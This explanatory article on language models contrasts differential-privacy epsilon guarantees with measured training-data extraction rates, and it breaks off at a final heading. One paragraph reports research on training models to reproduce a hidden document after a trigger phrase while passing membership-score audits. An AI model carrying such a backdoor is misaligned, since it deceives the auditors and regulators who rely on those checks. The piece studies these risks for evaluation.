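# Explaining an AI model's memorisation guarantees to non-experts: what carries over from research on epsilon

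## Epsilon and extraction rates: the two numbers to be explained

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for releasing results computed from personal data, such as a census table, a survey average or a trained AI model. It limits how much one person's data can change the result, and a number called epsilon (ε) expresses the limit. Computer scientists introduced the standard in 2006, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census.

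The second number comes from tests of language models, the AI systems that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, including personal details and copyrighted prose. Developers test how often this happens and publish the rate. "ε ≤ 2" and "a memorisation rate below 0.1%" are quite different kinds of statement, though they can look similar on the page. Most of the research on explaining such numbers to non-experts concerns only ε.

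### What epsilon limits

A workable definition of privacy has to isolate the part of an inference about a person that depends on that person's own record. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, show why it cannot simply forbid any release from which a reader could learn something unwelcome about someone. A study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 established the link between smoking and cancer, so anyone who meets a chain smoker born in 1990 can infer a raised risk of lung cancer, and an insurer can charge the smoker more for it. The smoker may resent the inference, but the study held no data about them and so cannot have breached their privacy. Differential privacy isolates the effect of a person's record by comparing the actual release with the one that would have come out if that record had been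 missing or different.

The comparison needs randomness. Suppose an office publishes a count of 52-year-old women, and the count is 523 with Jessie's record in the data and 522 without it. How much "523" reveals about Jessie depends on what else a reader knows, which nobody can list in advance. If the office adds random noise to the count, either dataset could produce 523, 522 or another nearby number. The office can then calculate how much the probability of each result differs between the two datasets, and that difference doesn't depend on what a reader knows.

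Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the standard definition. Take a randomised procedure A, two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a single extra record, and any set S of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

where e is the constant 2.718. In words: whatever result one cares to name, including a person's data makes it at most e^ε times as likely as leaving the data out. D and D′ can change places in the formula, so including the data also cannot make a result more than e^ε times *less* likely.

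At ε = 2 the factor is e², or about 7.4. A result with a 1 in 100 chance when Jessie's record is absent can have at most a 7.4 in 100 chance when it is present. Many results will move far less, but some procedures do reach this limit. In one of Kifer and colleagues' examples, a computer reports whether Jessie has a cancer record, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the false one otherwise. At ε = 2 the answer is true about 88 times in 100 and false about 12 times, a ratio of roughly 7.4. So an ε of 2, which may look small, allows the computer to publish an answer about Jessie's health that is right nearly nine times in ten.

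Because ε sits in an exponent, the protection also weakens much faster than the number grows:

| ε | Largest ratio (e^ε) | Ceiling for a result that occurs 1 time in 1,000 without the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 55 | 55 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 22,026 | practically no limit |

At ε = 0 the data has no influence on the result, so the result is useless. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, ε is typically below 1 for simple database statistics and is usually relaxed to 10 or less for deep learning, the family of methods behind language models. The bottom row of the table shows how little the bound alone rules out when ε is near 10.

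Most guarantees for AI models carry a second parameter, delta (δ), a very small allowance that the definition adds to the right-hand side of the inequality:

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) describe δ as the probability that the plain ε bound fails, and want it to be smaller than one divided by the number of records. If δ were equal to 1/n, an office could pick one record at random from a dataset of n people, publish it in full, and still satisfy the inequality with ε = 0, despite having completely exposed one person. Ponomareva and colleagues call this sort of failure catastrophic, but say that the commonly used noise methods do not fail this way, because a looser bound still holds when the ε bound fails. Kifer and colleagues warn that δ has no direct interpretation and that people often misread it,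 so "probability of failure" is at best a useful shorthand.

So far, a "record" has meant a person, but the definition doesn't require that. Whoever applies it must choose the privacy unit, which is what counts as one record in the guarantee. It might be a single training example or everything one user contributed, and these guarantees are very different if one user wrote 300 examples. In the blog post *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines points out that protecting people requires knowing which data came from whom, which he calls fundamentally impossible for a huge pile of crawled web pages. Developers then fall back on units that a computer can count, such as a fixed-length stretch of text.

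### Training a model with noise

When the release is a language model, the "result" in the definition is the model's parameters, the millions or billions of internal numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one the change to the parameters that would improve the model's prediction of it (the gradient), and applies the average of these changes. Abadi and colleagues alter the step to limit the influence of any one example. Their method draws the batch at random and shrinks, or clips, any individual change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise, scaled to that size, before updating the parameters. A calculation called a "privacy accountant" tracks the privacy loss accumulated over the steps, and its final total is the ε that the developer publishes.

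The ε reported for a training run depends heavily on the accounting method used to calculate it. For a run of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, a given level of noise and a δ of 0.00001, Abadi and colleagues obtained an ε of about 1.26 with their own method, while the best earlier method gave about 9.34. The training and the model were the same in both cases, and the figures differed only because the newer method gave a tighter proof. A published ε is therefore the tightest limit that somebody managed to prove, and the real exposure may be lower.

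### Memorisation and the extraction rate

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In the training data examined by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters, or 25 words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. If each of 50 tokens has a 50% chance, the model produces the passage less than once in a quadrillion attempts, but if each has a 96% chance, it does so about 13 times in 100.

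A model has memorised a specific training text if it gives that text a higher probability than general predictability explains. Predictability matters because a competent model can continue a number sequence or a stock phrase that was never in its training data. Extraction is a narrower notion and means getting the model to output a memorised text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model can hold a text in its parameters without reliably reproducing it under any prompt. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) catalogue differing definitions based on exact copying, approximate copying, how a tester prompts the model, and comparison with a model trained without the text.

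Testers most often measure memorisation by giving the model the first part of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the rest. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the training data includes the text "My phone number is 555-6789". If the prompt "My phone number is" produces those digits, the text is extractable. The model usually outputs the most probable token at every step, so a given prompt always yields the same output. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on its first Gemma models, describes what has become the customary form of the test. The developers sampled 10,000 documents from each source of training data, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each document, and counted the document as memorised if the next 50 tokens matched exactly. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also counts near-copies, with an edit distance of up to 10%. *Is Memorization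 Context-Sensitive?* (October 2026) still described this kind of test as the common way to measure memorisation.

The extraction rate is the share of tested training texts that a model reproduces under a stated test. Developers' reports usually call it the "memorization rate", and *Gemma 2* (2024) puts it below 0.1%, or fewer than 1 text in 1,000. The rate counts texts, each marked yes or no, and does not measure the chance that a user will run into copied text, though it is easily misread that way. A model can still reproduce a text marked "no". Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on an early Llama model from Meta. The model's single most probable continuation differed slightly from the book, so the usual test marks the passage "no". But when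 the model chose tokens with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, it produced the exact text about 1 time in 7, and something very close to it more than 1 time in 3.

An extraction rate also needs a baseline. A matched comparison provides one by running the same test on similar texts from outside the training data, which shows how often the model reproduces text just because it is predictable. With the 50-token test on Wikipedia passages, Cooper and colleagues found a rate of 0.74% for passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, compared with a baseline of 0.04% for passages from after its training cutoff.

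Membership inference is a related attack for working out from a model whether a given record was in its training data, without necessarily recovering the record's contents. Simple versions look for texts that the model predicts unusually well. Researchers use them both as attacks and to diagnose memorisation.

### A proof and a test result

An ε for a model is a formal guarantee. It is a bound proved from how the model was trained, and it holds whatever attack anyone tries. An extraction rate is measured by running particular tests on the finished model. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a model with a differential privacy guarantee, gives both. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0, with a δ of about one in nine billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A 50-token test on roughly a million training samples detected no memorisation. Reports on most other models, including Gemma 3, give only an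 extraction rate.

Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) note in *Advancing Differential Privacy* that simulated attacks give lower bounds on what a system discloses, and that the failure of one attack shows nothing about how the system would fare against others. A result of "no memorisation detected" therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

*Gemma*, however, calls the memorisation it finds a reasonable upper bound on the model's memorisation. This is true only in a loose, practical sense. The tester prompts with genuine training text, which an outsider may not have, but a longer prompt can extract much more. In a sample weighted towards frequently repeated text, Carlini and colleagues found that 33% of passages were extractable from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of prompt, and 65% with 450. The extraction figure is therefore not an upper bound in the sense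 that ε is, and a reader who sees the same phrase used for both has no way of telling.

### Who has to understand the numbers, and for what

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, explains how to judge promises about differential privacy. Its listed readers include policy makers, business owners, product managers, engineers and data scientists, who need the numbers for different decisions. The list does not include the public. As an example of the promises these readers face, NIST describes a hypothetical vendor who guarantees that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database.

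People whose data was or might be used in training have to decide whether to contribute it, withhold it or object. If a developer has already collected their text from the web, they can only decide whether to complain or ask for removal. They are concerned about what could become known about them that otherwise would not.

People using a model decide whether to treat its output as new text or as a possible copy of someone else's. If the developer trains on conversations, users also decide what to type into the model. A company that trains a model further on its own customer records faces both decisions and is also accountable to those customers.

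Regulators must judge whether a developer's claim is true, and separately whether the protection is enough. Courts increasingly have a similar task, because litigants now often cite research on extraction.

In differential privacy, analysts set ε or advise on it, and decide whether the noisy results are still accurate enough to use. Their counterparts at an AI developer also choose the extraction test and decide what to report from it. This work overlaps with that of regulators. Kifer and colleagues hold that policymakers must choose the privacy parameters, and so want explanations with as little technical content as possible.

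Since about 2018, researchers have tested how laypeople and analysts understand ε when it is presented in different wordings, numerical formats and pictures. Whether the results also apply to extraction rates is an open question, because ε is a ratio between two situations, only one of which ever happens, while an extraction rate is the share of texts extracted in a test that somebody actually ran. A format that helped by making the ratio concrete might not help when the number is already a count. The two numbers can also diverge, since a guarantee for each single copy of a text gives much weaker protection to a text that appears in thousands of copies. Anyone explaining an extraction rate therefore needs to ask whether each finding about ε concerned risk figures in general or only the unusual kind of ratio that ε measures.

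## What a differential privacy guarantee says about extraction, and what it leaves out

Someone whose phone number is in a training set usually wants to know whether the model will reveal it. Differential privacy instead limits how much more likely the model is to reveal the number because that record was in the data. The difference hardly matters for a number that nobody could have guessed, but it matters a great deal for text that was easy to predict.

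### A multiplier on an unknown chance

Once training is over, neither the user's prompt nor the sampling of tokens touches the training data again. Further processing of a differentially private result cannot weaken the guarantee, so the inequality that holds for the model's parameters also holds for its output. For a text that fits inside one privacy unit, and leaving δ aside, this gives

P[text appears, trained with it] ≤ e^ε × P[text appears, trained without it]

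The probability on the right is the baseline, the chance that a model that never saw the text would produce it anyway. The developer controls the multiplier, which is 7.4 at ε = 2. The baseline depends on the text and on how much of it the prompt reveals.

A single guess at a random nine-digit account number has a one in a billion baseline chance of being right, so the ceiling at ε = 2 is 7.4 in a billion. The closing paragraph of a common software licence might have a baseline of 95 in 100 once the prompt contains the rest of the licence. Multiplying 0.95 by 7.4 gives a number above 1, so this inequality sets no limit, and the model may print the paragraph almost every time.

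Both probabilities depend on the noise in training as well as the choice of tokens. So even with a ceiling of 7 in a million, a very rare training run could produce a model that always emits the text. The guarantee limits how often such runs happen, but it doesn't rule out that a particular finished model came from one.

### The reconstruction bound

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, turn this into a limit on an attacker. They imagine a secret drawn at random from a known distribution, such as the passwords that people tend to choose. The attacker knows the distribution, the training method and all the other records, inspects the trained model, and guesses. Let p₀ be the chance that the guess would be right if the model gave nothing away, and p₁ the chance given the model. In the form that Liu, Evans and Xiong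 (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, quote,

p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Without δ, access to the model multiplies the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε = 2. If p₀ is 0.3, the odds beforehand are 3 to 7, or 0.43, and access can raise them to at most about 3.17, a probability of 0.76. If p₀ is one in a million, the limit is about 7.4 in a million. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for a rare secret than for a predictable text.

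The 0.76 figure depends on which datasets the guarantee compares, a detail that published statements often omit. Swanberg and colleagues' proof compares datasets of equal size in which one record has been swapped for another, whereas the definition given earlier adds or removes a record. For adding or removing a record, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that the ceiling is the smaller of e^ε × p₀ and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − p₀). The second expression comes from applying the inequality to the attacker's failures. Without the record, the attacker fails 70 times in 100. Including the record can reduce that by a factor of at most 7.4, to about 9.5 in 100, which leaves a success rate of up to 0.905. Che and colleagues also construct a procedure that reaches the ceiling, so no proof could establish a lower one that holds for every procedure.

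| Chance of guessing without the record | Ceiling at ε = 2 if one record is swapped | Ceiling at ε = 2 if one record is added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7.4 in 1,000,000 | 7.4 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 in 1,000 | 7.4 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.9 in 100 | 7.4 in 100 |
| 10 in 100 | 45 in 100 | 74 in 100 |
| 30 in 100 | 76 in 100 | 91 in 100 |
| 90 in 100 | 99 in 100 | 99 in 100 |

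The accounting in *VaultGemma* uses a third convention, "zeroing-out", which compares a sequence with a blank in its place. The right-hand column is safer to quote for this convention.

Real secrets fall all along this table. Swanberg and colleagues compare random nine-digit numbers, nine-digit passwords that people chose, and names in Enron's emails, which an attacker guesses from the surrounding text. Some passwords are far more common than others, and people have used "123456789" about 43 million times. For each kind of secret, the researchers calculated the ε that would hold the attacker's gain to 5% of the possible gain, even for the secret that is easiest to guess. An ε of 17.8 or less is enough for random numbers, but names need 2.37 or less and passwords need 0.25 or less. An ε that easily protects random numbers can therefore leave a popular password exposed. This matters because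 testers usually plant random strings when they check a model for leaks.

All of these figures are upper limits, and actual attacks may succeed much less often. When Swanberg and colleagues attacked GPT-2 models that they had fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 10, their success fell well short of what an ideal attacker could achieve against the same kind of noise. A fuller description of the noise can also lower the limit. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has an ε of 10.6. A standard calculation from ε and δ gives a worst-case rise in an attacker's success rate of more than 99 percentage points, while a calculation from the whole curve of guarantees that the noise provides gives 52 points. The formula above is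 best treated as a quick and fairly pessimistic conversion.

### Choosing the baseline

Converting ε into a chance of extraction requires a value for p₀, which is easy to get wrong. Researchers can estimate p₀ with a reference model, as Swanberg and colleagues did when they used an ordinary GPT-2 for the names in the Enron emails. But p₀ depends on what an attacker knows, and an attacker may have information that GPT-2 lacks.

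Suppose a developer treats a ten-digit phone number as random, with a baseline of one in ten billion. If the attacker already knows the first six digits, only 10,000 possibilities remain, and the ceiling at ε = 2 is about 7.4 in 10,000. The baseline also has to account for the number of guesses, because an attacker who may submit 100 candidates starts with up to 100 times the chance. Che and colleagues also count the rest of the training data as part of what the attacker knows, so a secret paraphrased in another document has a high baseline.

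Kulynych and colleagues warn that setting the baseline too low can facilitate privacy theatre, which means presenting a weak protection as a strong one. The reported risk would be too small even though the arithmetic was correct. They want a transparent process for justifying the baseline. For a public release of a model, they suggest reporting the worst case over all baselines, which removes the need to choose one but gives a more alarming number.

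### Does privacy imply that text stays in?

Liu and colleagues argue that indistinguishability, which covers both differential privacy and low measured success at membership inference, is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing extraction. They write that differentially private training "does not constrain extractability risk".

Their formal proof is weaker than their claim. It compares the reconstruction bound with the highest advantage an attacker could have in telling two datasets apart, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The reconstruction bound is larger whenever p₀ exceeds (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1), which is about 0.30 at ε = 2 and never more than a third. But both expressions are upper limits, so one being larger doesn't show that any model combines low distinguishability with high extraction. The true values could both be zero. The proof in the other direction has the same gap.

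Simple examples still establish the conclusion. If a developer leaves a record out of training entirely, ε for that record is 0, the best possible protection, but the model will still complete the record if it is a stock licence or a famous quotation. In the other direction, if a developer publishes a note with the model stating whether a certain file was in the training data, everyone can tell that the file was there, but nobody can read its contents from the note.

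Che and colleagues construct a version of the second case inside a language model. At each step of a memorised passage, the model splits its probability evenly between the true token and a few decoys. Someone who already has the passage can see that the model favours each of its tokens. If the passage is 50 tokens long and each step has one decoy, anyone else would have to pick it out from 2^50, or about a quadrillion, equally likely passages.

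The two properties differ, but "does not constrain" goes too far, because the reconstruction bound, which Liu and colleagues quote themselves, is a constraint. Che and colleagues work out where it stops being useful. At ε = 2 (with δ = 0), an attacker can succeed more than half the time only if the chance of success without the record in the training data was already above 6.8 in 100. Any protected text that is extracted that often must therefore have been that easy to guess already. Che and colleagues note that the two papers set up the attack differently, since Liu and colleagues count queries to the model and Che and colleagues count the candidate answers the attacker submits, but the direction of the result still carries over.

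How much this matters depends on the harm. If the worry is that training on someone's data exposed them, a high baseline is a partial excuse, because the model would have produced the text without their record. Similarly, an insurer can infer a smoker's cancer risk from a study the smoker never joined. If the worry is copying, the excuse is much weaker. Liu and colleagues give the example of a famous copyrighted book. A model may easily predict the text, but the model's developer still isn't free to reproduce it. A publisher cares about the absolute chance that the model will reproduce the book, which ε alone doesn't limit.

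### Detecting a record and recovering it

Developers and auditors often use membership inference as a stand-in for extraction because it takes less computation. They assume that a model which reveals little about who was in its training data will also reveal little of the data itself. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned on the Enron emails. For each passage, they computed four membership scores and estimated the probability of extraction. Two scores measure how well the model predicts the passage. The other two correct for the passage's difficulty, one by how far a standard program can compress it and the other by how well a reference model predicts it.

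The uncorrected scores tracked extraction fairly closely, and the corrected ones much less so. The score based on a reference model was the best of the four at picking out training passages but had the weakest relationship with extraction. A corrected score measures how much training improved the prediction, while extraction depends on how good the prediction ended up in absolute terms. Some passages that were never in the training data were also easy to extract.

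In the same setting, differentially private fine-tuning lowered the extraction rate, but moving to a smaller ε made little further difference, especially for passages of only ten tokens. Liu and colleagues see this as support for their theorem, but it may have a more ordinary explanation. They also found that training passages were generally only slightly easier to extract than unseen ones, so most of the extracted text was probably predictable, and noise in training isn't meant to remove predictable text. These results come from one small model and one collection of emails, and a larger model trained on rarer material could behave differently.

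Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether membership scores identify which records in the fine-tuning data will be extracted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.69. One recent method scored only 0.54, although under some training settings it could score above 0.96 at separating training records from unseen ones. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained models with up to a billion parameters from scratch and likewise found no simple relationship between membership inference and other privacy measures.

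Passing a membership test is even weaker evidence if whoever trained the model wanted to pass it. Che and colleagues trained billion-parameter models to reproduce a document after a reserved trigger phrase and otherwise respond to it as they would to unseen text. A single prompt recovered the document word for word, but standard audits based on membership scores found no problem. Hiding a document this way requires control over the training run, so it matters mainly to a regulator who relies on a developer's own audit.

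### Repeated text

So far, the text has occupied one privacy unit. If it appears k times and each copy counts as a separate unit, the guarantee for a single copy is nearly irrelevant, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. The relevant comparison is with a dataset that contains no copies. Removing the copies one at a time produces that dataset, and each removal can change the probability by a factor of e^ε. After k removals the factor is e^(kε), so kε replaces ε in the guarantee. The allowance δ also grows, by more than a factor of k.

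For a secret with a baseline of one in a million and a guarantee of ε = 2 per copy, leaving δ aside:

| Copies | Effective ε | Largest ratio | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 55 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 403 in 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,026 | 2.2 in 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | practically no limit |

On paper, ten copies of a text are enough to turn a strong guarantee into an empty one, because the standard rule multiplies ε by the number of copies, k. Che and colleagues show that this kε rule somewhat overstates the possible memorisation, which they measure as how much training on a text can raise a score between 0 and 1. With two copies at ε = 1, the rule permits a rise of 0.762, but the true maximum is 0.632. The tighter bound hardly helps for a rare secret. At ε = 2, the ceiling on the chance of extraction still grows by the full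 factor of e^ε, about 7.4, with each copy until it passes roughly one in ten.

In practice, the picture looks a good deal better than the table suggests. Noor and colleagues planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, and then prompted four models of one to two billion parameters with the text that came before each value. Without privacy protection, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the values that appeared 5 times, 64% of those that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of the values that appeared up to 10 times, but 62% of those that appeared 50 times. Clipping each example's influence without adding noise meant that some models needed more copies of a value before they reproduced it. With clipping, however, Gemma 3 1B reproduced 83% of the values that appeared 50 times, more than with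 no protection.

With noise added at ε = 5 per example, the researchers recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, including those on values that appeared 50 times. For those values, the formal rule gives an effective ε of 250, which is too large to rule out extraction. Results at ε = 3 and ε = 8 were the same.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. The attacks used only the model's most probable output or ten random samples, and Noor and colleagues say that stronger attacks might succeed. The protected models had also learned much less than the unprotected ones. On a task with three possible answers, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, which is about what guessing would give. A model that learns little from its fine-tuning data will not repeat much of it. The experiment supports the claim "we recovered none of these values with these attacks",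 but not the claim that ε = 5 protects text that appears 50 times.

### What counts as one unit

The repetition rule makes the choice of privacy unit as important as ε. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on its support correspondence, and one customer has written 40 emails, each of which fills three training sequences. A guarantee of ε = 2 could mean any of the following:

- Per sequence, the customer's material fills 120 units, and the general rule gives an effective ε of 240 for everything they wrote.
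- Per document, it fills 40 units, for an effective ε of 80.
- Per user, it fills one unit, and ε is 2.

ε = 2 can be accurate in all three statements. The sequence-level version still gives this customer some protection. An account number they mentioned once, in one email, sits in a single sequence and gets the full protection of ε = 2. But the guarantee doesn't limit what the model could learn from the correspondence as a whole, such as a long dispute about a debt.

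Sequences also correspond poorly to documents. *VaultGemma* packed text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence can hold several short documents, and a long document can span several sequences (at least five for a document of 5,000 tokens). If the sampling of the training data drew a document more than once, each repeated sequence counted as a separate unit.

A per-person guarantee isn't achievable for crawled web text, and Kulynych and colleagues consider a single document the more feasible unit. Any risk calculated from a per-document guarantee applies to one document, not to a person whose details appear in several. User-level protection has a similar gap if "user" means the account that supplied the text, because it covers everything a customer wrote but not what other customers wrote about them.

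### Private fine-tuning on an unprotected model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a vast body of text produces a general model, and fine-tuning on a smaller dataset adapts it to a purpose. Differential privacy reduces accuracy and takes more computing power, so a common compromise is to pretrain normally and add noise only during fine-tuning.

The resulting guarantee compares two fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model, one with a given record in the fine-tuning data and one without it. The pretraining text is the same for both runs, so ε places no limit on how much of it the model reveals. *VaultGemma* warns that a model may have memorised personal details before private fine-tuning, that fine-tuning doesn't erase them, and that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security.

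The gap can also affect the fine-tuning data. If a customer's phone number was already on a web page that the model memorised, the baseline chance of extracting it is high before fine-tuning starts. The bank can truthfully say that its training added little to that chance, but the customer may still see the model output the number.

In *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini question whether using large web-scraped datasets should be regarded as privacy-preserving at all. They caution that publicising models pretrained on this data as "private" could cause harm and erode public trust in differential privacy. Their objection is that people put text on the web for particular readers and purposes, and may object to its reuse elsewhere even though it is publicly accessible. They don't dispute the mathematics,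 which is correct for the data it covers.

The reverse arrangement has the same limitation, because differential privacy protects only the data used in the stage of training where noise was added. VaultGemma's developers pretrained it with differential privacy, but when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without that protection, it reproduced 46% of the values that appeared 50 times in the training data.

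A differential privacy guarantee on training, however small its ε, does not cover privacy harms that arise outside training. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists five kinds of privacy incident, and the leakage of training data is only one of them. A provider can also expose chat logs, an AI agent can pass on documents it retrieved, and a model can infer where somebody lives from a harmless-looking post.

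### A checklist for reading a guarantee

- Find out which training data the guarantee covers. If the statement names only one stage, treat the others as unprotected.
- Find the privacy unit, then ask how many units one person's data or one long text could fill. Multiply ε by that number.
- Ask whether the developer removed duplicates before training, and whether remaining copies count as one unit or several.
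- Check that δ is well below one divided by the number of units.
- For predictable text, with a baseline above a few in 100, ask whether the definition swaps a record or adds and removes one.
- If the statement turns ε into a chance, look for the baseline, the number of guesses it allows and the reasons for choosing it.
- Decide whether the concern is what training on the data added or whether the text appears at all. If it is the second, ask for an extraction test as well.

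## Producing a memorisation figure that can be defended

Most developers train their language models without differential privacy, so the only memorisation figures they can publish are measured ones. These depend heavily on the design of the test. In their work on near-copies, Cooper and colleagues ran the 50-token test on OLMo 2 32B with 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and counted the results in four ways:

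| What counts as extraction | Exact match only | Up to 5 tokens of difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model's single most probable output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| A match has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The upper row gives results from the usual test. For the lower row, the researchers let the model choose among its 40 most probable tokens at each step and calculated how likely it was to produce the passage. All four rates are correct, but the highest is about four times the lowest, so a developer who publishes "0.61%" without describing the test tells readers very little.

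### Choices that move the figure

Exact matching is easy to explain, but it misses copies that any reader would recognise. When Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the 1 in 1,000 threshold only when near-copies were counted, and 1,289 of those had no chance of being reproduced exactly. In one case the difference was a space after a dash, and the model produced a near-copy about 78 times in 100. Even the 2.57% in the table is a lower limit, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens, and the researchers could add up the probabilities of only the most likely ones.

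The usual test also misses text copied from any document other than the one that supplied the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the full training data of three open models for matches with each output. When they prompted with the first 50 tokens of a training document, between 9.0% and 13.6% of outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the training data, but only 1.0% to 2.2% reproduced the document's own continuation. Part of the gap arises because the outputs were longer, up to 256 tokens, which left more room for a match. The search needs an index of all the training data. Building one for the largest model took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours, but a developer has the data and usually has enough computing power.

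A random sample of training texts is right for estimating an average, but it can miss the texts that people care about, partly because memorisation depends on how often a text is repeated. Xiong and colleagues report from earlier studies that models seldom memorise text that appears only a few times, and that models trained without removing duplicates produced about ten times as many memorised tokens. A developer who wants to make a claim about medical notes, or about one publisher's books, needs a sample of those. Liu and colleagues also point out that dividing a document into fixed blocks misses any extractable passage that crosses a boundary, so they move the test window one token at a time.

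Chance also affects the figure. When Cooper and colleagues later ran the exact-match test on a fresh sample of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74% of them instead of 0.61%. That is only 37 passages, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1%.

Liu and colleagues found that a randomness setting that made one passage more likely could make another less likely, so no fixed setting gives the worst case for every text. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling only from the 40 most probable tokens kept the share of extractable passages at about 1.5% even with 100,000 attempts, because a single token outside the top 40 makes the whole passage impossible to produce. If customers can change the randomness settings, the developer should test the range they can reach.

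For a diffusion language model, a test report should also include the number of steps used to generate text. These models start from blanks and fill them in over a number of steps, instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* that, if the order of filling is fixed, dividing the work into finer steps never lowers the chance of an exact copy and can raise it. The proof assumes that more correct context never makes the right tokens less likely.

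In a finished product, the user's text usually reaches the model together with instructions or retrieved documents. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* placed an extra document in front of 50,000 prompts from web text and measured how the probability of the original continuation changed in three models. The extra document reduced the number of extractable texts overall. Texts with a high probability mostly stayed extractable, especially after longer prompts, and some texts became extractable only with the document present. Nearly all the changes affected texts close to the cut-off, a probability of about 1 in 9 million. A test of the model on its own should therefore find most of the strongly memorised text, but it will miss some cases that appear only in the product.

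### Repeated attempts

A chance that looks negligible for one attempt can become large over many. If the model has probability p of producing a text on each independent attempt, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it produces the text at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a text with a 0.1% chance per attempt:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one copy |
|---|---|
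| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A thousand attempts produce one copy on average, but the chance of getting at least one is 63%, because some runs of a thousand contain several copies and others contain none.

The formula also gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success. For a 95% chance, it is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), so the *Gatsby* passage that an early Llama model produced 1 time in 7 needs about 20 attempts. Many researchers now define extraction this way. Luo and colleagues use a version in which a text is "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" if n attempts produce it with probability at least p, where p is now the chance over all n attempts rather than the chance on each one. A rate based on this definition can't be interpreted unless the developer gives both n and p.

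Liu and colleagues prove that no strategy of n attempts, even one that adapts as it goes, can do better than repeating the best single attempt. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of success, provided p is the chance under the best available prompt and settings. If the model always takes the most probable token, repeating an attempt achieves nothing.

The formula works for one text with a known chance of a match, so putting an average rate into it is a mistake. A developer who wants a rate over many attempts has to apply the formula to each text separately and then average the results. When Barmina and colleagues used training text as the prompt, up to 13.6% of single outputs contained a long match. At that rate, the formula gives a 77% chance of at least one long match in ten attempts. The tests found that at most 35.9% of prompts led to a long match within ten outputs,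 because the matches kept coming from the same prompts.

### When a test finds nothing

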